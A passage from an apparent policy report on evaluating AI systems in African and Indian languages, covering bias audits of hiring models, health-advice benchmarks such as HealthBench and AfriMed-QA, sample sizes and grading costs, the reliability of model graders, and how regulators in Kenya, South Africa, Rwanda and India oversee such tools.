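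*SAFARI* also reports how often six leading models endorsed the stereotypes. In English, the rates ranged from 19 to 36 per cent for Kenya, from 5 to 21 per cent for Ghana and from 8 to 19 per cent for Nigeria. Every model endorsed more of the Ghanaian stereotypes in Akan than in English, and more of the Nigerian ones in Hausa, but five of the six endorsed fewer of the Kenyan ones in Swahili. Evaluators therefore can't rely on English tests alone, or assume that models are always more prejudiced in a local language.

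These rates don't predict what a model would do with a CV, as the Indian results show. An auditor in Nairobi could test this by putting Kikuyu and Luo surnames on otherwise identical applications, or by changing the mother tongue listed. She would first need to check that Kenyans recognise the background each detail is meant to signal. Tan and colleagues did a similar check by asking 32 volunteers to guess each applicant's background. The test would cost far less than a clinical trial and put no real applicant at risk.

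### Systems in use

The tests of hiring models described so far don't show what happened to people who applied for real jobs. Pinsent Masons' account confirms that South African employers use these tools, but not which models they use or whom the models reject. The South African employment rulings with invented citations were about dismissal and discipline rather than hiring.

Evidence of this kind is new even in the United States. In May 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reported on what it called the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. According to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, the study covered 4 million applications and found that a tool could pass a bias audit overall while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles.

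The same could easily happen with caste. In this invented example, 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| Job | Dalit applicants shortlisted | Other applicants shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 60 | 50 |
| Engineer | 10 | 20 |
| Both together | 70 | 70 |

An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would find no disparity, even though Dalit engineers had half the chance that other engineers had. Detecting the gap would require the employer to keep records for each job and someone to know which applicants were Dalit.

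Indian employers may not record caste, but an auditor could estimate it from surnames. Zaveri and Shah classified names with a free tool that uses census data for about 140 million people in 19 states to give the probability that a surname belongs to each caste group. The estimate would often be wrong for an individual, since the same surname can indicate different castes in different regions, but it could reveal a large gap between castes across thousands of applications. The auditor would still need the employer to share its shortlists and rejections.

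## Are there enough local data to test with?

To test its text line, the Nigerian charity would need four kinds of data. A model needs Hausa text to learn the language. The test needs questions with answers that are correct in Nigeria. The model's replies need grades from people who know both Hausa and medicine. After launch, records of harm would reveal dangers that the test missed.

Health has more of all this than law or hiring, where nobody seems to have published a comparable African test.

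### Text to learn from

FineWeb2, a collection of web text for training models, has more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English. According to Azime and colleagues, 13.3 per cent are in Russian and less than 0.5 per cent are in African languages. They also compared GPT-4o's results in 14 African languages with the amount of web text in each. GPT-4o generally did better in languages with more text. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, though 14 languages are too few for a precise estimate.

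Their report groups African languages by how ready they are for a safety benchmark. The criteria are the amount of web text, the quality of a Gemini model's translations, the number of speakers, and whether any country where people speak the language has a national AI policy.

| Group | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Kinyarwanda |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi |
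| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Kikuyu, Luganda |
| Foundational support needed | Roughly 2,000 | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Fully ready" means that somebody could reasonably write a safety benchmark in the language, not that one exists or that models are safe in it. Hausa is in the top group, yet Onuoha and colleagues found no native Hausa material on self-harm in the safety resources they audited. The policy criterion is also a weak guide to whether testing is practical, because a national AI policy in Uganda would count in Luganda's favour without adding any Luganda text.

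Testers often make a test by running an English one through translation software, so it is useful to know how good the translation is. Translation software works worst in the languages with the least text, so faults in those languages are the most likely to go unnoticed.

The total amount of text in a language is also a poor guide to its content. Kinyarwanda is in the top group, but *KinyaMed* (2026), a project to build medical cases in the language, found "almost nothing in a patient's voice". Two of the main Kinyarwanda collections contain only news. The most useful clinical material was a set of questions that community health workers had asked clinicians, and health workers describe a child's illness differently from a worried mother.

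### HealthBench and its critics

The best-known test of health advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of its 5,000 conversations from situations that physicians had listed. The scoring rules come from 262 physicians in 60 countries, who together cover 49 languages (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

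Each conversation has its own criteria, worth positive points for good content or negative points for errors and dangers. The score for a reply is

points earned / highest possible number of positive points

and a model's overall score is the average across conversations, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

In an invented case, a pregnant woman reports heavy bleeding. The criteria give six points for telling her to go to hospital at once and four for telling her to call 911. A reply that tells a woman in Kano to have a neighbour drive her to the nearest hospital would score 0.6, although it leaves out only an American phone number.

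This problem arose in practice when researchers used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) reports that answers based on Indian laws or prices lost points because the criteria were based on American legal protections or costs in dollars. The researchers still found HealthBench useful for identifying weaknesses. They suggest keeping it and adding region-specific checks with dates, so that correct answers for India get credit.

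In Japan, the scoring criteria needed much more work than the conversations. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that nearly 17 per cent of the conversations contained something that didn't fit Japanese medicine. More than 60 per cent of the criteria it classified needed changes or didn't apply, but only 189 were unusable and 2,855 could be adapted. A later project, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), therefore rewrites both the conversations and the criteria, with physicians involved, instead of just translating them.

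All of HealthBench's criteria are in English, which can distort the scores of replies in other languages. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes exploratory checks in which English replies to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish replies. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish replies. A Hausa service could therefore lose points for answering in Hausa.

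A more basic objection is about who decides what is correct. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that a benchmark built on physicians' opinions can turn regional habits into scoring rules, and that HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose tying each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and to the strength of the evidence behind it.

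That would make scores easier to check, but someone still has to choose the guideline. *Beyond the Benchmark*, from Qhala, the Nairobi company where several of these researchers work, cites a study that found frontline health workers in Kenya using more than 90 different guidelines. Other countries have too few guidelines to cover the cases that nurses see.

### Questions written in Africa

The largest African collection is *AfriMed-QA*, with 15,275 questions in English written by 621 contributors from 16 countries (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024). About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, and 10,000 are questions that ordinary people and clinicians wrote in response to prompts about common illnesses. Only 5,444 questions have human answers, so most of the collection shows what people might ask without showing what a good answer would be.

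The researchers tested 30 models in 2024. On the experts' multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 17 per cent for a very small Gemma model to 79 per cent for GPT-4o, which scored about nine points higher on American exam questions. These scores are old, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *AfriMed-QA* page still lists the test as unsaturated, which means it can still distinguish between good models.

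Surprisingly, the models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on the experts' questions, possibly because trainees had written most of the former. A question doesn't test knowledge of Ugandan medicine just because it mentions Kampala. A translated foreign exam doesn't test that knowledge either, though it does measure how well a model handles the language. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) translated tests that included clinical exam questions into African languages and found that GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 points lower, on average across 11 languages, than in English.

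In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) built the Alama Health question set from Kenya's national guidelines. They divided the guidelines into short passages and had a Gemini model write scenarios, questions and answers from them in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians then corrected the material, and experts reviewed it blind. The set contains thousands of question-and-answer pairs on common outpatient conditions, and the first tests found significant gaps in models' performance.

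Writing questions from guidelines is cheap and ties each answer to a passage that anyone can look up. But these questions tend to include exactly the details that the guidelines identify as important, which patients often leave out.

PATH, a global health nonprofit, asked health workers to supply the questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda. Nurses rejected 1,534 as incomplete or unclear. Linguists corrected the automatic transcripts and translations of the remaining 5,609, and local doctors and nurses wrote answers. Expert clinicians then graded the answers to 506 questions. Gemini 2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and scores were about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English.

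*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes the Kenyan set, which is only in English and began with 7,606 scenarios from 145 nurses in three counties. Six family physicians graded answers to about 500 of the scenarios. They gave five models between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for following guidelines, and gave the Kenyan clinicians 2.86. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience. The clinicians wrote by hand, and their median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how good Kenyan clinicians are, but the scenarios are still useful for comparing models.

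Both sets are at least partly public. PATH also promises a public Nigerian set in *Large language models for health equity*, but doesn't seem to have published a paper on it. The Hausa charity therefore has good examples from Rwanda and Kenya but no large set it could use directly.

### Building one test item

The charity could write its own items from Nigerian guidelines, as Gabriel and colleagues did for their small Hausa study. Each of their items came with a clinical point that a good answer must include and statements that it must not contain. For malaria, Nigerian guidance requires a test before treatment and recommends drugs that combine an artemisinin with another medicine. It prohibits artemisinin tablets taken alone, and chloroquine for the most dangerous form of malaria. An invented item could look like this:

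| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | My son is three and has had a fever since yesterday. I have some chloroquine left from last year. Can I give it to him? |
| Required point | Take him for a malaria test before giving any malaria medicine |
| Forbidden statements | Give him the chloroquine; give him artemisinin tablets alone; treat him for malaria without a test |

The writer of a test item should record the guideline's edition and page, so that somebody can update the item when the rule changes. *KinyaMed* drew on published guidance for its cases but doesn't name the documents, because nobody has checked which document supports which case. An outsider therefore can't easily check that the medical content is correct.

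Next, a fluent speaker writes the question in Hausa, using the words a mother would text. A second translator, who hasn't read the English original, translates it back. If "fever" comes back as "malaria", the Hausa version gives the model a diagnosis the mother doesn't have, and the first translator needs to change it.

Back-translation catches changes of meaning well but is a poor test of whether a sentence sounds natural. A stiff Hausa sentence may translate back perfectly. The Malawian phrase for a woman's waters breaking, "I have thrown away water", would look like a mistake when translated back, though a woman might write just that. Someone who talks to patients should therefore read the local version too.

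Two people then grade each reply without knowing which model wrote it or how the other person graded it. At least one should be a clinician. Graders in the Hausa study disagreed about how to score a useless reply to an emergency, so the charity should decide this before grading starts. It should also have a third person settle disagreements and publish how often the first two agreed.

PATH's *Designing Trust* offers organisations a step-by-step guide to building such datasets. The process is slow, but the charity can reuse the questions whenever it changes models. It would have to collect and grade new replies each time.

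### How many answers are enough

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for missed emergencies also applies to harmful advice. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of answers are harmful, a tester needs to check about 300 answers and find none harmful.

Existing test sets become small once a tester divides them by language or subject. The table shows how high the true rate of harm could still be if every answer in a test were harmless. It includes IyawoBench, a Nigerian set of 200 cases covering eight illnesses that cause fever (*IyawoBench v2.0*, 2026).

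| Answers | Number | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| IyawoBench, average per illness | 25 | 11% |
| PATH's Kenyan set, largest number graded in one category | 46 | 6% |
| PATH's Rwandan set, all questions on gender-based violence | 72 | 4% |
| PATH's Rwandan set, graded in Kinyarwanda | 105 | 3% |
| Enough for a limit of 1% | 300 | 1% |

A national service might cover five languages and ten conditions. Setting a separate limit of 1 per cent for each of the 50 combinations takes 300 answers per combination, or 15,000 in total. With two graders per answer, that makes 30,000 gradings. PATH paid its Rwandan graders $9.17 per answer, a rate that would bring the total to about $275,000. Those graders scored eleven aspects of each answer, so a simple judgement of harm should be cheaper. But even at five minutes per grading, the work would take 2,500 hours from clinicians who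 are already scarce.

Even 15,000 answers may be too few. Suppose a model gives harmful advice once in 200 answers, which is half the permitted rate of one in 100. It would have about a 78 per cent chance of failing a test that used 300 answers and allowed no harmful ones. A tester who allows one harmful answer needs about 475 answers to support the same limit.

Each of the 50 tests also has a 5 per cent chance of passing a model whose true rate is exactly 1 per cent, so a model with that rate in every combination would pass two or three tests by luck, on average. To be 95 per cent confident in all 50 limits together, the tester would need about 690 answers for each combination, or roughly 34,500 in total.

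The 300 answers must also come from different questions that resemble what users ask. Asking about the same feverish child 300 times shows only how the model handles that case, and changing the child's age and name each time adds little.

Pooling the results across conditions would require far fewer test answers. If 30 answers on each of ten conditions were all harmless, the charity could set a limit of 1 per cent on the average harm rate in Hausa. This is a fair test if the claim is about the average message and the sample has the same mix of conditions as the real traffic. But it could hide a dangerous weakness on one condition, because 30 harmless answers about bleeding in pregnancy are compatible with a harm rate of nearly 10 per cent on that subject.

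Within a language, it is reasonable to pool minor complaints with similar risks, but emergencies need their own samples. Pooling languages is harder to justify, because the same language model can do well in Hausa and badly in Yoruba. Statistical models that partly pool the data are a compromise. They use results from one group to improve estimates for similar groups, but they don't create information about a subject with hardly any answers. The Kenyan researchers used such a statistical model for their overall comparison, but decided that 507 cases were too few to report each of their twelve categories separately.

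A small charity testing one language and three emergencies, each with its own limit, would need only 900 answers and 1,800 gradings, which would cost about $16,500 at the Rwandan rate.

### Can a model do the grading?

Grading is the largest expense, so testers increasingly use another model to do it. HealthBench does this, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 graded as well as physicians on all 34 criteria it checked.

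The best test in an African setting gave a less encouraging result. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models grade answers from PATH's Rwandan set and compared their scores with those of six Rwandan clinicians. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of eleven criteria, and combining several models raised that only to five. GPT-5 was usually too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually too lenient.

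All five model graders gave nearly perfect scores for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians found some bias. Four of the graders differed more from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English, though for Gemini the change could be due to chance. The fifth, GPT-OSS, was closer to the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda.

Even a match on one criterion doesn't show that a grader judges individual answers well. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as matching if its average score was very probably within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average, so a grader could miss every dangerous answer and still match if it was too harsh on others. Models and clinicians agreed little on individual answers, with an average kappa of 0.22. Clinicians didn't agree very well with each other either, at 0.32.

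The type of question probably explains part of the difference from HealthBench. HealthBench's graders decide whether a reply meets a specific criterion, such as naming the right dose, whereas those in the Rwandan study gave marks out of five for broad qualities. An item with a required point and forbidden statements is closer to HealthBench's method. A model can more easily check whether a reply recommends chloroquine than rate its "understanding of local context". Williams and colleagues also gave the graders only simple instructions, and today's models may do better.

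The amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how well a model grades in it. *HealMed* compared a model's grades with medical experts' on a five-point scale. The grades were within one point of each other for 95.6 per cent of the Thai answers, 88.9 per cent of the Chinese and 64.4 per cent of the Japanese, although Japanese has far more text than Thai. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring, GPT-5.2 generally gave lower marks than native speakers of ten African languages, and disagreed with them more in Yoruba and Zulu than in some others. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking the grader separately in each language before relying on it.

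*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work on model graders, including a case in which nobody evaluated the grader. In another case, GPT-4o agreed moderately with people about whether a text assumed someone's gender (κ = 0.42), but hardly at all about the text's quality (κ = 0.03).

For a safety claim, the most important number is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches. If that share is *s*, and the grader flags nothing in *n* answers, the true rate of harm is below about

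3 / (*s* × *n*)

A grader that catches half of the harmful answers would need to check 600 answers, instead of 300, to support a limit of 1 per cent. This would cost about $73 at the 12 cents per answer that Claude cost in Kinyarwanda. Two Rwandan clinicians grading 300 answers would cost about $5,500.

To estimate *s*, the charity could have clinicians write a few hundred harmful Hausa replies, mix them with good ones, and count how many the grader flags. It could reuse this set with each new version of the service. The estimate might be too optimistic, since deliberate mistakes are often cruder than real ones. A real mistake can get past a grader if it is fluent, as when the AI judge praised a false answer about a Hausa millet dish. Clinicians would therefore still have to read everything the grader flagged and a random sample of the replies it passed.

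### Records of harm, and who may see them

Testers can check only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and no guideline would have prompted them to check whether a model understood the abbreviation "FGC" as Penda's clinicians use it. Agweyu and colleagues could discover that error, and the harmful advice, only because Penda had kept electronic records for physicians to review. A charity that stores only its text messages could find the bad replies, but not what happened to the women who received them.

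There seems to be no public collection of cases of harm from health chatbots in African languages that links the patient's question, the model's version and reply, and the outcome. Without one, a charity running a chatbot in Kano can't learn from a death that a similar service in Kisumu has already investigated.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it may appear, because a service can be tested on a random sample of its answers. The sample size needed to show that harm is below a given limit hardly depends on how many answers the service gives. Grading 300 answers a month at $9.17 each, the rate Rutunda and colleagues paid, would cost about $33,000 a year with one grader and twice that with two. They estimate that checking every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that rate, if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working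 day. A monthly sample would show whether harm was common, but it would usually come too late to help the patients concerned and would miss rare disasters.

Privacy is harder to deal with. Real messages are the most realistic test material, but a woman who writes to a pregnancy service about bleeding or violence at home isn't agreeing to let researchers publish her words. Removing her name may not protect her if the message mentions her village and an unusual illness. Even a private test can disclose the message, because using most leading models means sending it to a developer's servers abroad. A charity can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but then it isn't testing the frontier model it may want to use.

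PATH avoided publishing patients' messages by asking health workers to write typical cases. IyawoBench contains artificial cases generated from statistics on 1,200 visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State, so it includes no individual patient's data. Both methods protect patients but lose some of the odd phrasing and missing details that make real messages difficult. A charity could instead ask women for permission to use their messages in testing, making clear that refusing won't affect their care. It could then let outside testers work on the messages without taking copies.

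AfriMed-QA's licence forbids commercial use, which protects contributors from having companies profit freely from their work but may also deter a local start-up from testing with it. The Rwandan health workers received smartphones and travel costs but no direct payment for their questions, while the project paid the nurses, linguists and graders. *KinyaMed* reproduced no text from guidelines because the clinical facts are free to use but the wording is copyrighted. A health ministry could remove that obstacle by publishing its guidelines under an open licence.

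It also matters who builds the test. *IyàwóBench* (2026) discloses that its developer founded the clinical service whose visits supplied the benchmark's statistics, and that the service runs on Claude Sonnet, one of the six models in the first comparison. Often only the operator of a service has the data to build a realistic test, so outsiders need enough access to check that test.

If the charity publishes every question, developers may train their next models on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score could then come from memorized answers. The charity could publish some questions so that others can judge their quality, and keep the rest private for testing.

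## Can national and regional regulators do the testing?

Good test questions protect people only if someone can require services to take the test and close those that fail. People who favour public testing want a regulator to do this. A regulator would need the legal power to demand evidence, the technical ability to judge it, and the ability to act on a bad result.

An organisation can easily have one of these without the others. A health ministry may be entitled to see the Hausa text line's results but employ nobody who would notice that all 300 test questions described the same feverish child. A university team would notice, but couldn't make the charity hand over its results. A regulator with a strong law and good statisticians may still have little power over a developer with no office or staff in the country.

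### When a language model counts as a medical device

Health regulators have the clearest legal power, because they already decide which medical devices companies may sell. In Kenya, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board does this. The definition of a medical device in Kenya Law's *Pharmacy and Poisons Act* includes software and depends on the use the manufacturer intends. RegDesk's *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*, a summary by a company that sells regulatory services, lists diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease among the purposes that count.

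The table applies that definition to four kinds of product. The answers are inferences from the wording, not rulings by the Board.

| Product | Purpose its maker states | A medical device in Kenya? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that warns clinical officers about doubtful treatment plans | Improving diagnosis and treatment | Very probably |
| Text line that sorts pregnant women's messages by urgency | Spotting danger signs | Probably |
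| Text line that sends appointment reminders and advice on diet | Health education | Unclear |
| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject | Probably not |

A woman could send the same message about bleeding to the urgent-message line and to the general chatbot, and the same model could write the same reply to both. Only the urgent-message line would need the Board's approval. The rules don't cover the chatbot as long as its developer claims no medical purpose for it, whatever users ask. South African and Indian law also depend on the intended purpose, so a general chatbot can fall outside the rules there too.

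The exemption is sensible because without it the makers of search engines and encyclopaedias, where people look up their symptoms, would also need approval. But it places the burden of regulation on the organisation that takes the most care. A charity that adds national guidelines and hires a nurse gives its product a medical purpose and must follow the rules, while a chatbot that advises far more patients is exempt. This also gives the charity a reason to call its service "health information" and not mention triage.

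A regulator could close part of this gap by looking at a company's advertising as well as its terms of use. If a billboard in Nairobi showed a mother asking a chatbot about her child's rash, the Board could reasonably treat that as a statement of intended use. If the company never mentions health, the Board has little evidence of intended use, even if a million Kenyans consult the chatbot about illness.

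### What health regulators ask for

In April 2026 the Kenyan board published a guideline on medical software. According to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026), makers must prove that their software is safe and accurate before it enters the market, and the board is paying special attention to AI. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on medical devices, told the paper that software engineers would have to register. The guideline treats standalone software separately from software built into hardware such as an MRI machine (Techweez, 2026). A language model that advises clinicians would normally count as standalone.

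Press reports differ on whether the guideline is in force. The Star describes it as a current requirement, while Health Business calls the rules "proposed" and Dawan Africa calls the guideline a draft. Even if it is binding, how much it helps Swahili speakers depends on what the Board accepts as proof of accuracy. A maker could submit a high score on an English medical exam, and the Board would need to know why that isn't enough.

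South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, has issued more guidance. Its *Guidelines on Clinical Evaluation of Medical Devices* (2025) took effect in August 2025, and a communication, *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), followed in September. But SAHPRA had not yet begun to register medical devices at that time, although regulations published in 2016 require it. Until registration starts, makers do not routinely have to show SAHPRA their evidence for a particular product before selling it.

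Once registration starts, SAHPRA plans to save work by relying on other regulators' decisions. Its draft *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (November 2025) covers product registration, clinical trials and monitoring after sale. Reliance makes sense for an infusion pump, which works the same way in South Africa as in the United States. It is much riskier for a language model, because an American reviewer has no reason to test it in Zulu. South Africa could approve a model on evidence that doesn't cover most of its patients' first languages.

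The first full version of SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026) contains a partial remedy. SAHPRA reserves the right to request more information about a device's safety and performance, so it could ask for a test in Zulu even if a foreign regulator had already approved the product.

Rwanda has also written rules for this kind of product. The foreword to Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) discusses AI. A version dated June 2025 has placeholder letters instead of a document number, so it may not have been final. India has classed software with a medical purpose as a medical device since 2020, and its drug regulator issued draft guidance on such software in October 2025.

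None of these four regulators seems to have announced approving or refusing a language model for advising clinicians or patients, so nobody can tell from their decisions how much local evidence they would require.

In each country, much of the skill needed to judge such evidence lies outside the regulator. Kenya's AI Safety Institute has taken part in international tests, but the Pharmacy and Poisons Board has the power to keep a medical product off the market. Rwandan clinicians graded hundreds of model answers for PATH's study. SAHPRA turned to experts from PATH and the Clinton Health Access Initiative for its AI requirements, and received comments through their networks from companies including Roche and Apple. A regulator short of specialists has to use outside experts, and SAHPRA was right to name them, but some of the organisations that commented sell health technology.

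The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind today's leading chatbots, recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models and applications for health care. It also recommends independent audits after release for models in wide use. No government has to follow this guidance. An earlier ITU overview, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), has even less force because it is expressly a discussion of concepts rather than guidance.

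The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body based in Kigali, could spare national regulators some duplicated work. Its treaty covers medical devices as well as medicines and allows it to coordinate reviews, offer scientific opinions and support countries without their own specialists. National regulators would generally still decide what companies may sell. For a maternal-health assistant used in ten countries, the agency could examine the developer's documents and security once, but each language would still need its own test. The agency is new and still has much to do on medicines, so it probably won't start on language models soon.

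### Laws on AI in general

Medical device rules don't cover legal research tools, hiring software or most general chatbots. A general AI law could.

Kenya and Ethiopia have introduced AI bills. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u explain that both bills follow the European Union in sorting AI systems by risk, banning the most dangerous and setting requirements for others. Kenya's bill would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee to regulate AI. Both bills were still drafts in June 2026, and neither seems to have become law since. Nigeria, Egypt and Morocco were then only considering legislation. The Nigerian charity therefore has to rely mainly on older health and data laws.

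India has chosen not to write a general AI law for now. Its government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi fit this approach. But the day after they were announced, Abhishek Singh, who helps lead the government's India AI Mission, was already asking how to get companies to comply, according to Digital Watch. Without a law, the government can't fine a company for breaking its promise to test in Indian languages, though it can embarrass the company or refuse to buy from it.

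Olorunju (2026) writes in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* that the country has several efforts under way on responsible AI, none of which has the force of law. Olorunju thinks South Africa has enough laws but lacks coherence, because several bodies claim the same responsibilities and nobody is sure who authorises what. Suppose a hiring model rejects a qualified applicant because of her surname. She could plausibly complain to a labour, data-protection or human-rights body, and each might refer her to another.

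### The invented references in South Africa's draft policy

South Africa's draft national AI policy proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority (Peyton, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*). It also proposed an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI (News24, 2026, *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations*). The government withdrew the draft sixteen days after publishing it.

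The early dates in the table come from SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) and Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The June dates come from SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) and ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March to 1 April | The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment |
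| 10 April | The government published it and invited comments until 10 June |
| 24 to 25 April | An organisation called Article One wrote to the minister about problems in the draft, and News24 reported invented references |
| 26 April | Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announced the withdrawal |
| 26 May | Malatsi and his officials answered questions in parliament |
| 5 June | The Cabinet announced its approval of the withdrawal |
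| 12 June | A notice in the Government Gazette made the withdrawal official |

News24 reviewed the draft's 67 references and concluded that at least six were invented. Of the five examples it published, four name a real journal in which the article does not appear, and the fifth names a journal that doesn't seem to exist. The department first said the errors were "minor referencing discrepancies" that didn't affect the policy's substance, but the minister soon said that the failure had compromised the draft's credibility.

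How the references got into the draft is less clear. Moonstone reports that two suspended officials acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used to edit the document. Nobody had disclosed this during the drafting. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told parliament that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When asked whether the invented references had been in that document, she did not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing.

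The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands. All five of News24's examples have titles about Africa, four of them about South Africa, and a Chilean document would have had little reason to cite them. Perhaps a chatbot produced local-looking references while adapting the Chilean text, but no official has said so.

Moloto (2026) says in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* that officials used AI to draft the policy. The department has acknowledged using it only for editing.

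Malatsi conceded that his office had not verified each reference and that the department had no system for detecting undeclared use of AI, ITWeb reports. When the same hearing turned to whether the government had the capability to lead policy on such a fast-moving subject, he answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." By then he had appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the next draft, which the department will still write.

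Another department had the same problem. Four days after Malatsi's announcement, the home affairs department was suspending two senior officials over invented references in a Cabinet-approved paper on immigration, according to *Schreiber suspends home affairs officials over fake AI references* (McLeod, 2026).

The withdrawal delayed South Africa's AI policy but did not take away any power to test AI, because the document was a draft policy and not a law. In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising to put one before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March, as Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. In October an official said that the public would not see it before March, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.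 If the new draft keeps the proposed safety institute, the government will still have to consult on it, fund it and staff it.

Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) suggests that the withdrawal raises questions about the state's ability to regulate AI. This worry is fair because officials who accept a reference without checking it might also accept a developer's test report unchecked. But SAHPRA, not the communications department, reviews medical devices, and its reviewers may well be more careful.

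Outsiders found the false references within about two weeks because the draft was public. Companies' applications to regulators are usually confidential, so an invented or irrelevant study in one could go unnoticed for years. A regulator with few specialists could get free help from outsiders by publishing a summary of the evidence behind each approval, including the languages tested and the number of answers graded.

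### Skills, money and access

Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, East and Southeast Asia and Latin America about the obstacles to testing. They came from civil society, universities and assurance firms, so their answers are better evidence of the shortages AI testers face than of those government regulators face. The two groups probably face many of the same shortages, because they recruit from the same small pool.

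Regulators face a serious shortage of skills. Technical testing needs people who understand machine learning, programming and statistics. Judging a model's effects on society takes other training, for example in sociology or history, and testing a medical or legal service also requires clinicians or lawyers. In many developing countries, relevant courses are few and expensive, and people who complete them often leave for better-paid jobs in richer countries. One interviewee said that certification bodies lacked the money and staff to add AI to their work.

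Many interviewees also called computing power a major obstacle. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models, and renting specialised processors from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month. Access to a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers, can cost thousands of dollars for a large test.

India and Brazil have small government budgets for AI safety compared with Britain and the United States. Dias puts India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million. Britain's AI institute received $65 million in 2025 and the American one $82 million. A test of five languages and ten medical conditions costs about $275,000, so India's allocation would pay for about seven and leave little for staff.

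Computing power matters less for a narrow local test than these figures suggest. A leading model's grading in Rwanda cost 12 cents an answer. Even at that price, the charity's 900 Hausa answers would cost $108, compared with about $16,500 for the human graders. The scarce resource is clinicians who speak Hausa, and Nigeria has far more of them than California does. A regulator needs to own or rent processors mainly to run open-weight models itself or to compare many models on huge benchmarks.

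Privacy law can make testing more expensive. To assess AI safety without breaking local and regional data laws, AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use two complicated techniques: federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's own devices, and blockchain cryptography. Dias writes that anonymising the data could have given equivalent protection at a fraction of the cost, but the laws did not allow it. Legislators could fix this without weakening patients' privacy much, for instance by allowing approved testers to work on anonymised records.

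Another problem is that American law forbids companies from giving foreign authorities the content of personal communications, even anonymised, unless the countries have a suitable treaty or agreement. Suppose a Kenyan woman dies after following a general chatbot's advice. The Kenyan authorities might be unable to get the conversation from the American developer, and could then read it only if it was still on her phone. If she had written to a Kenyan charity's text line instead, they could ask the charity for its records. Regulators therefore have much better access to evidence about local services than about chatbots that people use directly.

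Dias also warns of diplomatic backlash. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on foreign companies, and the EU has faced tariff threats in response. Most developing countries have less leverage than the EU, especially if they depend on foreign aid. The warning is Dias's own inference, not something the interviewees reported, and Dias gives no example of a developing country that was punished for requiring AI tests. The risk is probably greater when a government orders an American developer to hand over its model than when it asks a domestic business, such as a Kenyan clinic chain, for test results in Swahili.

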